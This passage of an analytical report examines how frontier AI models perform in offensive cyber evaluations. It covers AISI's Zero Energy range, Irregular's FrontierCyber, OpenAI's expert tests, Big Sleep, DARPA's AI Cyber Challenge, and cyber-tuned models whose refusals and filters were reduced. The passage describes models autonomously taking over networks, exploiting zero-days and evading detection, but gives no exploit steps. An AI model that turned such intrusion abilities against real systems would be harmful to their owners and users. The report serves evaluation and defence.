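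The networks are also small. Each range in AgentCyberRange has between 15 and 23 internal machines, and the largest networks in RangeBench have about 50 that the agent can see. The university network in the test by Lin and colleagues had about 8,000. RangeBench's results suggest that extra machines mainly make attacks take longer, but none of its networks is close to the size of the university's.

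Most of these ranges also have a planted route, so a model that keeps looking will eventually look in the right place. A real intruder may spend weeks on a network that has no usable weakness. Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no planted route, but AISI reports that Astra solved it in every completed run.

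## Hardened networks and real products

After models began to finish The Last Ones, AISI built harder ranges with advice from the UK government's cybersecurity agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest of these is Zero Energy. In Irregular's FrontierCyber, models attack real phones, databases and other products instead of simulated companies. OpenAI had experts test Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. These are the hardest tests with published results, and their results conflict on whether models can defeat hardened targets, meaning systems with current fixes and strong security controls.

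### Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture, as Zorz reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, each with its own accounts and administrators, so an intruder who takes over the corporate section doesn't automatically control the research section. Administrators do their most sensitive work on a dedicated machine, the systems sign or encrypt internal traffic, and security software monitors the computers for malicious activity.

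AISI gave each model a machine with standard attack tools and a network connection, but no account on the company's systems. The model had to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research section and prove it by recovering a protected value tied to the main administrator's password. AISI told the model only this objective. AISI had not planted a route to it, so a model could have failed because the network had no usable weakness.

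| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that reached the goal | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | | $429 | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

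The five hours in Constantin's headline come from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took almost three times as long and cost more than three times as much. Thesis9 also objects to news coverage that compared the five hours with AISI's five months of work, because building a network and breaking into one are different tasks.

Even the median cost of $168 is low. It would pay for less than three hours of a professional penetration tester's work at the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues used. But this covers only the use of the model, and an attacker would also need a version without safeguards.

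GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. A cap of 50 million, which AISI has used for its advanced narrow tasks, would have stopped at least half of the runs before they finished, so the reported success rate would have been 50% or less.

AISI was most struck by how the two Astra models worked. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned on different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. By contrast, the agents in AgentCyberRange, a different test with different models, were bad at using information from one system to attack the next. For example, they broke into a company wiki and then failed to search it properly.

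### Twelve successes on one network

A model that succeeds 12 times in a row may still fail sometimes. If its true success rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of 12 successes is *p*^12. That chance falls to 5% when

*p* = 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78,

so the one-sided 95% lower bound on GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate is about 78%. The same calculation gives about 76% for GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes. The test therefore can't show which of the two is more reliable, although it does show that the newer one was faster and cheaper.

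The bound applies only to Zero Energy as AISI set it up. All 12 runs faced the same machines with the same weaknesses, so they are 12 samples of the model's behaviour on a single network. Suppose GPT-6.2 Astra could always break into 30% of networks with this level of protection and never into the other 70%. It would still score 12 out of 12 if Zero Energy were among the 30%.

Even if AISI had picked Zero Energy at random from all such networks, one success would only show, at the same level of confidence, that the model can break into more than 5% of them. Another hundred runs on Zero Energy would raise the 78% figure, but only tests on more networks could raise the 5% figure.

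### The conditions of the test

A misconfigured router affected the result more than anything else. It let the models reach internal services that should have been accessible only after they broke into the outward-facing machines. The models still had no passwords, but AISI describes their position as assumed compromise, as if an intruder already had a foothold. The result is therefore good evidence that the models can take over a protected network from inside, but much weaker evidence that they can get in.

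Other testing suggests that a model's starting position can determine whether its attack succeeds. The US consulting firm Booz Allen tested models on attacks that ran from first access to full control of a network, and scored them from traffic records and security logs instead of the models' own claims. Claude Mythos took administrator control on every attempt when it started with a stolen employee credential. It was also the only model that succeeded with no credentials, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version of Zero Energy.

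Security software ran automatically while the models attacked the network, but no person or AI agent investigated its warnings or tried to remove the intruder. AISI therefore draws no conclusion about whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or cause real damage. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted more than 15 hours, which would have given an alert security team time to react. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in only about half of its attempts at Irregular's evasion tasks, which is some evidence that a team would have noticed something.

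AISI also turned off a group of Windows protections, including one that isolates login secrets, because they did not work well with its virtual machine setup. The software fixes on the network dated from before September 2026, so they were at least two months old when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A company that followed its own security advice would have had these protections turned on and newer fixes installed.

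AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards off, as in most capability tests. OpenAI told The Guardian that it later launched the model with tighter safeguards for high-risk cyber work.

Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and runs entirely on the company's own machines, which AISI considers unusual today. It has no cloud services, real users or forgotten old equipment. These differences could have helped the models by giving them less to search through, or hindered them by giving them fewer ways in.

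The lack of internet access clearly held the models back, and AISI believes that a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve the results. It calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is right for the range the models were tested on, but it may not be right for the range AISI meant to build, because the models might do worse without the extra access. No published run has tested that.

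### The National Cyber Security Centre's response

The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), by Peter Haigh, argues that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. The agency wants them to review their risk assessments and resilience now.

An organisation deciding whether to review its security needs to know whether the chance of a successful attack has risen enough to justify the cost of a review. A $168 attack on a network that experts had tried to secure is a good reason to think so, even though one range is weak evidence of how many networks such attacks would compromise. Many organisations are also less carefully protected than Zero Energy, although they may have people watching their networks.

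A better objection to the urgency is that criminals can't easily get Astra without its safeguards, though how reassuring that is depends on what they can get instead.

### AISI's other new ranges

A week after the Zero Energy results, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported on a model that anyone can download. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, in November. Anyone who downloads them can run the model privately and remove its safeguards, and Moonshot cannot recall the weights.

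AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June and has since surpassed. The two models performed comparably on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that neither finished Zero Energy.

One of the new ranges, Doing Life, is a small company network that follows basic security guidance. Every machine runs real-time antivirus software, the weaker login methods are disabled, and the machines sign their network traffic. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. Ten runs each are too few to show which model is better, and one could easily be twice as good as the other.

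Both models used the same scaffold and tools, with no internet access. AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards disabled but used Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offered it, and Kimi refused none of the tasks. Kimi's deployed behaviour on these ranges therefore matched its capability, whereas Astra's deployed behaviour is very different from its capability. Moonshot had said that it cut hacking data from the model before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The cut may have weakened Kimi, but the model could still sometimes take over a network with basic protections.

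*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports a cost of about $42 per successful run. If that figure excludes failed runs, and those cost about as much, an attacker would spend about $140 per success (42/0.3). Either amount is small next to the likely value of a company's data.

These results make the NCSC's advice look more reasonable. A company with basic protections already has to consider a model that criminals can run without permission, and Zero Energy's stronger protections have so far held against it.

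### How FrontierCyber is built

AISI's designers choose every machine and setting in their ranges, and as the router error showed, they can accidentally leave a way in. Irregular's FrontierCyber avoids some of this by using real products, with their normal defences wherever the test setup allows. The products include phones, routers, databases, browsers and the libraries that programs use to open images or documents.

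Each challenge sets a goal and a starting position, leaves the route to the model, and uses a hidden flag to verify success. In one, the model controls an app with no special permissions on a physical phone and has to get a file from the phone's downloads folder. In another, it has to build a website that can run code on the machine of anyone who opens it. In a harder phone challenge, the model can only send the phone a text message at the start and has to gain access that survives a restart.

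Most of these goals require the model to find a vulnerability it hasn't been told about. Some challenges instead use an older version of a product with a documented vulnerability and require the model to work out the exploit. Irregular labels these challenges separately because finding a flaw and exploiting a known one are different abilities.

Irregular predicts each challenge's difficulty from features such as the programming language, how closely researchers have examined the code, how often they have found flaws in it, the model's starting privileges, the strength of the defences and the number of steps an attack would probably need. For a phone, it takes the score of the closest software it can assess, such as the browser, and multiplies it by factors for the entry point, the goal and the device. It then rates each challenge Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite.

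After the runs, Irregular compares its predictions with what the models achieved, including partial progress. It detects partial progress by placing markers in the products. For example, a phone's browser shouldn't be able to learn which other apps are on the phone, so Irregular installs an app with a distinctive name. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got information from outside the browser, and may have found an unknown vulnerability even if it never reaches the goal. Experts review the unclear cases with help from an AI grader, which Irregular has calibrated against their judgements.

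Real products also change. A patch can close the only route to a goal, and a public announcement can turn the search for a zero-day into the much easier exploitation of a documented vulnerability. Irregular therefore uses dated snapshots that freeze the challenges, product versions and scoring rules. It compares models only when it has run them on the same snapshot at about the same time, because even a frozen challenge becomes easier once someone publishes the flaw.

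In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, or about 10%. In the later comparison with Astra, it solved 34 of 226, or 15%. Sol's average on CyScenarioBench was 28% in the first report and 27% in the second, so the model had not generally improved between them. The challenges had probably changed. Comparing Astra's score with Sol's first result would suggest that the success rate had roughly quadrupled, but on the same snapshot it rose by a factor of about 2.5.

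### What Astra solved

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

If the bands measured difficulty well, success rates would fall from each band to the next. Sol's rate instead rose slightly from Easy to Hard. The differences are small enough to be chance, since one extra solve in a band of 70 challenges adds 1.4 percentage points, but even a flat rate would mean the bands failed to predict Sol's success. Astra did much better on the Easy challenges than on the others, as expected, but it solved a larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones.

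Irregular warns that a prediction for a single challenge can be wrong and that results are meaningful only across the whole suite, but the problem here affects whole bands of challenges. The features that Irregular uses may describe what makes a product hard for human researchers, while other things may make it hard for models, as in the studies of time horizons.

The total number of challenges solved is more informative than the highest difficulty level a model can reach, which is Irregular's measure of capability. Sol and Astra are equal on that measure, since both solved Hard challenges and neither solved an Elite one. But Astra solved 52 more challenges than Sol under the same conditions, and that difference doesn't depend on how Irregular sorted the challenges by difficulty.

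The Elite band did differ from the others, but it seems to be small. Sol solved 34 challenges. If the percentages are shares of challenges solved, it solved no more than 17% of any band, so the three lower bands hold at least about 200 challenges. Allowing for rounding, that leaves at most about 30 in the Elite band. A model that can solve nearly 10% of such challenges could plausibly fail all 30.

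Astra's solved challenges included several zero-days that Sol had missed. One, in a widely used database, let Astra run code on the server and affected several release lines, including the newest version at the time. Irregular also reports that Astra's successful runs cost substantially less than Sol's at the same price per token. A little earlier, Sol had found serious flaws in a database and in current phones, but Irregular did not count them as a new level of ability because GPT-5.5 had already found the worst of them.

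One of Sol's successes is harder to classify because it relied on a published fix. The software's developers had added the fix to its public code 55 minutes before the test began. Sol noticed the change, suspected that the installed version still had the flaw, and completed the challenge about five hours after the fix appeared. Ordinary users received the fix four days later. Sol had not found the flaw unaided, so this success is weak evidence that it can discover zero-days, but it does show how quickly a model can turn a published fix into an exploit. A company that installs updates once a month would be exposed for much longer than five hours.

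### OpenAI's expert-led tests

OpenAI based its case for rating Astra Critical partly on expert-led tests against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI reports that Astra found previously unknown vulnerabilities in both and combined them into working attacks. The browser attack gave control of the computer running the browser, and the operating system attack turned an ordinary user's access into full control.

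In OpenAI's browser test, Astra got through the sandbox, the barrier that keeps code from a web page away from the rest of the computer. That goes further than anything Irregular has described. Astra also ran its own code through a common browser's JavaScript engine in FrontierCyber, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox. With it on, the attack would have needed a second vulnerability to escape.

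OpenAI's announcement omits the names of the products, the number of attempts, the cost and any targets on which Astra failed. A single working attack is enough to show that an ability exists, but without these details it is hard to judge how reliable the ability is. OpenAI also doesn't say how far the experts steered the model, which matters because its definition of Critical requires zero-day exploits "without human intervention".

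### The disagreement over "hardened"

Irregular tested the same model, also in cooperation with OpenAI, and concluded that its successes did not extend to fully hardened targets. OpenAI concluded that Astra could defeat well-protected systems. AISI later said its Zero Energy results support OpenAI's rating.

| | Target | Known departures from full protection | Result for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
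| FrontierCyber | Many real products | Browser sandbox off in at least one challenge | 86 of 226 solved, none of them Elite |
| OpenAI's expert-led tests | A browser and an operating system | None reported | Working attacks on both |
| Zero Energy | A simulated company network | Some Windows protections off, older fixes, unintended internal access, no defenders | Solved in all 11 completed runs |

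Part of the disagreement is probably about what "hardened" means. The industry has no agreed definition, and Irregular's "fully hardened" may be a stricter standard than OpenAI's "hardened". A browser with every default protection on could meet OpenAI's standard but not Irregular's.

The amount of human help may matter more. An expert can redirect a model that is on an unproductive path, give it a better tool or restart it. Irregular's runs have a fixed starting position, set of tools and budget. Astra might be able to defeat a hardened browser with a specialist's help but fail without it. In that case, OpenAI's tests would be strong evidence of uplift to experts but weaker evidence of the independent ability described in OpenAI's definition.

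Irregular's finding is also limited to one set of runs. A few dozen failures on the hardest challenges don't establish that Astra can't succeed against such targets, but they make routine success unlikely.

Zero Energy is more relevant to the other condition in OpenAI's definition, a new kind of complete attack on a hardened target from only a broad goal, than to the zero-day condition. It provides good evidence that the attacks were new and that no human helped, because AISI planted no route and gave the models only an objective. It provides weaker evidence that the target was hardened and the attacks were complete, because the network's security patches were out of date, some of its protections were off, and the models started with access that a complete attack would have had to gain first.

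The three tests make it very likely that Astra can overcome some strong protections, but they don't show whether it can reliably overcome all of them at once. AISI could help settle this by rerunning Zero Energy with current fixes, the missing protections, the intended starting position and a team of defenders. OpenAI could give its two targets, the browser and the operating system, to Irregular, which would run Astra on them under fixed conditions without expert help. If Astra failed, the experts had probably supplied something essential in the earlier tests. If it succeeded, Irregular would have to explain what more "fully hardened" requires.

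## Big Sleep and other systems that search real software for flaws

FrontierCyber's zero-days were by-products of a test, but other teams run AI agents over real software mainly to find flaws and get them fixed. Their discoveries are evidence of what the agents can do. Nobody planted these flaws, so there is no published solution that a model could have memorized, and maintainers often confirm that a flaw is real by fixing it. However, nobody knows how many flaws a search missed, and the teams rarely publish their failure rates.

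Google's Big Sleep is one of the best-known of these systems, and some press reports misdescribe it.

### Project Naptime

Big Sleep grew out of Project Naptime, which began in mid-2023 at Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for zero-days. The name is a joke about researchers napping while the software does their job. Two members of the team, Glazunov and Brand (2024), describe Naptime as a scaffold that gives a language model the tools of a human researcher:

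- a code browser, for looking up a function and every place that uses it
- a Python interpreter, for calculations and for building complicated inputs
- a debugger, for running the program and inspecting it at chosen points
- a reporter, for announcing success or giving up

When the model reports success, a separate controller checks whether the program actually crashes, so a false report doesn't take up a person's time. The model makes several independent attempts because Glazunov and Brand found that exploring several ideas within one attempt was very inefficient.

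Naptime was tested on CyberSecEval 2, a set of small artificial programs from Meta. In Meta's version, the model saw a whole program and had to answer immediately, without writing out its reasoning or trying anything out. The table shows scores, out of 1.00, on tasks that require the model to exploit a buffer overflow, a flaw that allows data to be written past the end of a block of memory.

| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Naptime, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 20 attempts |
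|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

The scaffold greatly improved the two larger models' results, even in a single attempt, but helped the smaller models much less. In another group of tasks, some programs had an easy unintended solution, and removing it lowered GPT-4 Turbo's best score from 0.76 to 0.55.

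Glazunov and Brand did not think these scores showed that the models were useful researchers yet, because much of real security research is working out where to look.

### The SQLite discoveries

Google DeepMind joined the project, which became Big Sleep. Its first published success came in October 2024 with SQLite, a widely used database program. An entrant in a US government competition, the AI Cyber Challenge, had found a flaw in SQLite earlier that year, and the Big Sleep team wanted to see whether its agent could find a more serious one.

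The Big Sleep team collected recent changes to SQLite's code, gave the agent a change as a starting point, and asked it to find related problems that might still be there (Google Project Zero, 2024). Running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, the agent found a memory error that an attacker could probably have exploited. The error was only loosely related to the change the agent started from. SQLite's developers fixed it the day they received the report, before it reached an official release, so it never put users at risk.

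The team then tried to find the same flaw by fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks, but didn't find it in 150 hours of processor time. The team still thought a fuzzer built specially for the target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep. The team's account covers one successful run and omits how many changes the agent examined and how many runs failed, so it shows that Gemini 1.5 Pro could find such a flaw, but not how reliably.

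Google announced another SQLite discovery in July 2025. Joyce (2025), a vice president at Google, writes in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that attackers already knew about this flaw and were about to use it. Google combined its intelligence on the attackers with Big Sleep's search and reported the flaw before they could exploit it. Joyce adds that a person doing Big Sleep's job would have had to compare two versions of the code, which suggests that the agent had a fairly narrow area to search. Google refused to share details, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*. The case is good evidence that the agent was useful, though it does little to show that the agent would have found the flaw without the intelligence.

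### Later counts

In August 2025 Google published 20 flaws found by Big Sleep. iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI* reports that their potential impact ranged from low to high and that the affected software included a multimedia framework and an embeddable JavaScript engine. According to Dataconomy (2025), a Google spokesperson said that the agent found and reproduced each flaw without human intervention and that a human expert checked the results before Google reported them. In November Apple credited Big Sleep with finding five flaws in WebKit, Safari's browser engine (The Hacker News, 2025). Apple's *About the security content of Safari 26.2* credits it with one more, in an entry from January 2026.

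By mid-2026, Big Sleep was a routine part of Chrome's development. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that Big Sleep and CodeMender, a Google agent that also writes fixes, check all changes to Chrome's code every 24 hours. In May, these checks stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users.

The same post reports that versions 149 and 150 of Chrome fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. Many people and systems contributed to that total, so it isn't a count of Big Sleep's finds. The Chrome team built another scaffold in early 2026 that can run several companies' models, and by March outside researchers had sent in more bug reports than in all of 2025.

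### A scaffold or a model?

Google calls Big Sleep an agent. It evolved from Naptime, a scaffold that Google describes as "model-agnostic", meaning that different models can run in it. Naptime's best scores came from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and the 2024 SQLite discovery used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose model. Google's descriptions don't support the claim in The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use* that Big Sleep is "a large language model" Google developed to find vulnerabilities.

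Google has models with extra training for security work and gives them separate names. *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) presents one of them and mentions Big Sleep only as the name of a team that had built a test for the model.

It is less clear which model Big Sleep uses now, because neither Joyce nor the Chrome team names the model behind the later finds. Google may have switched to a fine-tuned model since 2024, when Glazunov and Brand suggested that records of successful searches could help to fine-tune models. Big Sleep's later results therefore reflect an unnamed model combined with specialised tools and expert checking, and they can't show what a general Gemini model would find alone.

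### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the AI Cyber Challenge for systems that find and fix flaws without human help. Unlike most searches of real software, the competition had a known number of flaws to find. For the final in August 2025, the organisers added 63 flaws to real open-source programs. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven finalists' systems together found 54 of them (86%) and fixed 43 (68%). At the semi-final a year earlier, the systems had found 37%.

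The finalists also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java programs and 6 in C programs. The teams supplied fixes for 11 of the Java flaws but none of the C flaws, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*.

DARPA's widely quoted cost of $152 per task is the average cost of a success, and one flaw could produce several successes. Different teams could succeed with the same flaw, and one team could score separately for demonstrating it, fixing it and judging a report about it. The total cost was $359,000 for 72 different flaws, planted and real, or about $5,000 per flaw. A single team would have spent less, because the seven teams duplicated each other's work, but $5,000 is a better guide than $152 to what the competition paid for each new discovery.

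Only $82,000 of the total went on language models. Every team also used fuzzing. In five of the seven systems, the fuzzers used the models' output as inputs to vary, and in three, the models received data on which code the fuzzers had reached. The results therefore can't show how many flaws the models would have found without fuzzing.

Team Atlanta won the competition with 392.8 points, and the security firm Trail of Bits came second with 219.4. *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the competition, attributes most of the difference in scores to whether the systems kept running, rather than to skill at finding flaws. Two systems probably stalled when one large program filled their disks. Another crashed when it ran out of memory, and its only output afterwards was more than 1,200 demonstrations of a single flaw.

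Teams also lost points for false reports. For most teams, more than 80% of flaw reports and more than 75% of fixes were correct. Theori, a team of US and South Korean researchers, got only 62% and 32% right, mostly because of bursts of invalid submissions on a few challenges. Without the penalty for errors, it would have come second instead of third.

### Mythos Preview and the work left to maintainers

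Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, told a US congressional subcommittee that Anthropic's Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model (Meserole 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). About 50 organisations received access. SecurityWeek reports that one of them, Mozilla, used the model to help find more than 270 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. Mozilla's developers know and maintain Firefox's code, so they are well placed to judge whether a finding is real.

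UC Today's *Google Previews Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* quotes a software founder, Illia Martyn, who credits Mythos with finding 23,000 potential vulnerabilities in a thousand open-source projects. This much larger number should be treated with more caution, because someone still has to check whether the vulnerabilities are real. The Chrome team used to need 5 to 30 minutes, and sometimes longer, to assess one security report. At that rate, assessing 23,000 reports would take about 1,900 to 11,500 hours, not including the time to fix any flaws.

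In open-source projects, much of this work falls on volunteers. The It's FOSS article *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"* describes a dispute over a flaw that Big Sleep found in FFmpeg, a set of programs for handling video. The flaw was in code for playing video from a 1995 computer game. FFmpeg's maintainers objected to a rich company searching volunteers' code for flaws without supplying fixes. They did not say the report was false.

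Even correct reports can slow a project down. In *fuzzer and security issues*, FFmpeg developer Michael (2025) named the continuous stream of security reports as one reason for a late release. Big Sleep's reports were only part of that stream, which also included 17 open security flaws found by ordinary fuzzing. Google has since done more to supply fixes, and by October 2025 its CodeMender system had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

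### AISI's search of its own cloud platform

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which AISI used several frontier models to look for flaws in the cloud platform its researchers work on. The exercise took place on a separate copy of the platform with the same defences but no real users or data. AISI's staff assumed that an attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's work or passwords.

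The simplest of the three methods used a coding agent to review the platform's source code. It produced the most reports rated "high" or "critical", but many of the flaws were less serious than the model had suggested or impossible to exploit. Some were deliberate design choices, and others were already blocked by other parts of the code. Only the most experienced engineers could sort the reports, so this method took the most human time, even though it was the easiest to start.

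In the other two methods, the model tested its ideas on the running system, alone in one and with a security researcher approving each action in the other. Both methods found a flaw in how the platform kept users apart. Exploiting it took five steps and let an ordinary user reach other users' data without those users doing anything. AISI's engineers could follow the attack once they saw it but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. They have since fixed the flaw.

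One model found the route for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. These figures leave out two weeks of work by AISI's engineering, security and cyber teams, which almost certainly cost far more. An attacker with less knowledge of the platform might also have needed more tokens.

The exercise also tested whether the agents would be detected, which most searches for flaws don't do. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of the aggressive behaviour, such as repeated attempts to take on other accounts' permissions.

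### From a flaw to an attack

AISI's five-step route was a working attack from a stated starting position. Most items in a count of vulnerabilities are not.

An attacker may be unable to reach faulty code. The flaw that Big Sleep found in SQLite in 2024 was real, but no official release contained it. The FFmpeg flaw is in a decoder for a 1995 game. Its danger depends on whether programs that people actually use would pass a malicious file to that decoder, which the game's age alone doesn't settle.

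A reachable flaw may also be useless to an attacker. Apple describes only an unexpected crash for some of the WebKit flaws Big Sleep found, and a crash may not give an attacker any control. Wang and colleagues note that a modern exploit usually has to combine several such effects.

Other flaws are valuable only in combination. In early 2026 the Chrome team's scaffold found one that had been in the browser for more than 13 years. An attacker could use it to trick Chrome into reading files on the user's computer, but only after taking control of the part of the browser that displays web pages. The flaw would then let the attacker escape the barrier meant to contain them. Severity ratings for single flaws can therefore be too low as well as too high.

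Finding a flaw can also help attackers, even when the finder only wants to fix it. Chrome's fixes become public before users receive them, and in FrontierCyber, GPT-5.6 Sol took about five hours to exploit a flaw using its published fix. Finding more flaws therefore makes users safer only if updates reach them quickly.

### Why these records rank models poorly

Comparing Mozilla's 270 vulnerabilities with Big Sleep's 20 doesn't show that Mythos Preview is better at finding flaws, because Big Sleep is a scaffold and Mythos Preview is a model. SecurityWeek also points out that Google was among the organisations with access to Mythos and that it was unclear which model had found Chrome's flaws.

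Targets differ as well. The security company AISLE reports that its AI system found all 12 zero-days announced in a January 2026 release of OpenSSL, a library that much of the internet uses for encryption. It also claims 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws catalogued in 2025, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026). Twelve is far fewer than Mozilla's 270, but flaws may be much harder to find in software that had only 14 catalogued in a year.

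The number of flaws an agent finds also depends on whether another agent searched first. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and two equally good agents would each find 60% of whatever is there. The first finds 60, and the developers fix them. The second then finds 24 of the remaining 40, or fewer if the two agents tend to notice the same flaws. Their published totals would differ even though neither agent is better.

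Effort is harder to correct for, because few teams publish the number of searches, the cost and the failures alongside the flaws they found. Meserole argues that Mythos Preview's discoveries continued a trend rather than marking a jump, and points to the single SQLite flaw from the AI Cyber Challenge in 2024 and the roughly 20 from Big Sleep in 2025. These counts show that AI systems were finding zero-days well before Mythos Preview, but they don't measure how fast the models improved, because organisations were also spending more on searching.

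A fair comparison tests each model on the same code with the same budget, and has experts check every report. Google came close to this in a test on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, with a fixed number of calls to each model. The general version of Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash found 47 confirmed issues, and Anthropic's larger Claude Opus 4.6 found 36.

### Can small models find the same flaws?

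The V8 result is relevant to a dispute about how much the choice of model matters for finding flaws. If small, cheap models in good scaffolds can find the same flaws as frontier models, restricting access to the strongest models will do little to stop attackers from discovering them.

Popa and Flynn argue for using small models because a large program has too many paths through its code for a single call to an expensive model to examine them all, and many calls to a cheap model can examine more of them for the same money. AISI's exercise offers some support for this, since every model it used found something worth fixing.

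Google's V8 test is weaker evidence than it looks. Google sells Flash, the small model that did well, and Opus 4.6 was no longer Anthropic's strongest model by July 2026. Google says later models from rivals refused the tasks in a related test. The totals also don't show whether Flash found the same flaws as Opus or mostly different ones.

A model may need a certain level of ability before a scaffold can help it. Glazunov and Brand saw smaller models struggle to look up code, write a test input, run it and report the result within one attempt. In Naptime, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 even with 20 attempts, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.71 with one. Flash's score rose to 0.72 when the researchers added a sentence telling the model to find and exploit a vulnerability. Much of its apparent weakness came from unclear instructions, although it still needed 20 attempts to match GPT-4 Turbo's score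 with one.

Another reply is that recognising a flaw is easier than finding it. A small model may spot the problem when someone shows it the faulty function, but in a real search most functions are sound, and it has to leave those alone. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, of which 10 have serious flaws, and compare two invented models:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed functions it recognises | 80% | 90% |
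| Sound functions it wrongly flags | 5% | 0.5% |
| Real flaws in its reports | 8 | 9 |
| False reports | About 500 | About 50 |
| Checking time at 30 minutes a report | About 254 hours | About 30 hours |

A test that used only the 10 flawed functions would make the models look almost equal. But in a search of the whole program, the small model would give the people checking its reports more than eight times as much work, which could easily outweigh its lower price.

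A small model could leave the checking of suspected flaws to a scaffold. This works well for memory errors, because a computer can run the suspicious input and see whether the program crashes, as Naptime did. It works less well for the design and permission mistakes in AISI's source-code review, where experienced engineers had to decide which were real problems. Small models are therefore most likely to keep up with large ones on flaws that a machine can confirm.

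The evidence for a gap is stronger for tasks that go beyond finding single flaws. In AISI's exercise, only the most capable models combined several flaws to reach data they had no permission to see. ExploitBench showed a similar pattern among large models, which all reached the faulty code but differed greatly in what they could do with it.

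## Models tuned or unlocked for cyber work

Gemini 3.5 Flash, which did well in Google's search for V8 flaws, is a general model. Google also makes versions of its Flash models for security specialists, and OpenAI does the same with its GPT models.

A developer can adapt a model for cyber work by giving it extra training on security work, by letting it answer requests that the public version refuses, or both. The extra training may let the model do things it couldn't do before, while answering more requests only gives customers the use of abilities it already had. Product names and press coverage blur this distinction. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) called GPT-5.6-Cyber a "more cyber-permissive version" of GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had also trained it to be better at finding zero-days and building exploits.

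### What each product changes

Filters outside an OpenAI model may block a security request, or the model itself may refuse because it was trained to. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers of permissive access. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general models without the outside filters. Daybreak Red gives them models tuned for cyber work, with extra training that improves some skills and reduces refusals.

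OpenAI measured the effect on a set of advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or getting around a login check. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with public access and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Removing the filters made little difference because Sol itself still declined almost all of the requests. OpenAI used further training to reduce those refusals, so some of the extra training in a tuned model may make it more willing to comply without making it more skilled.

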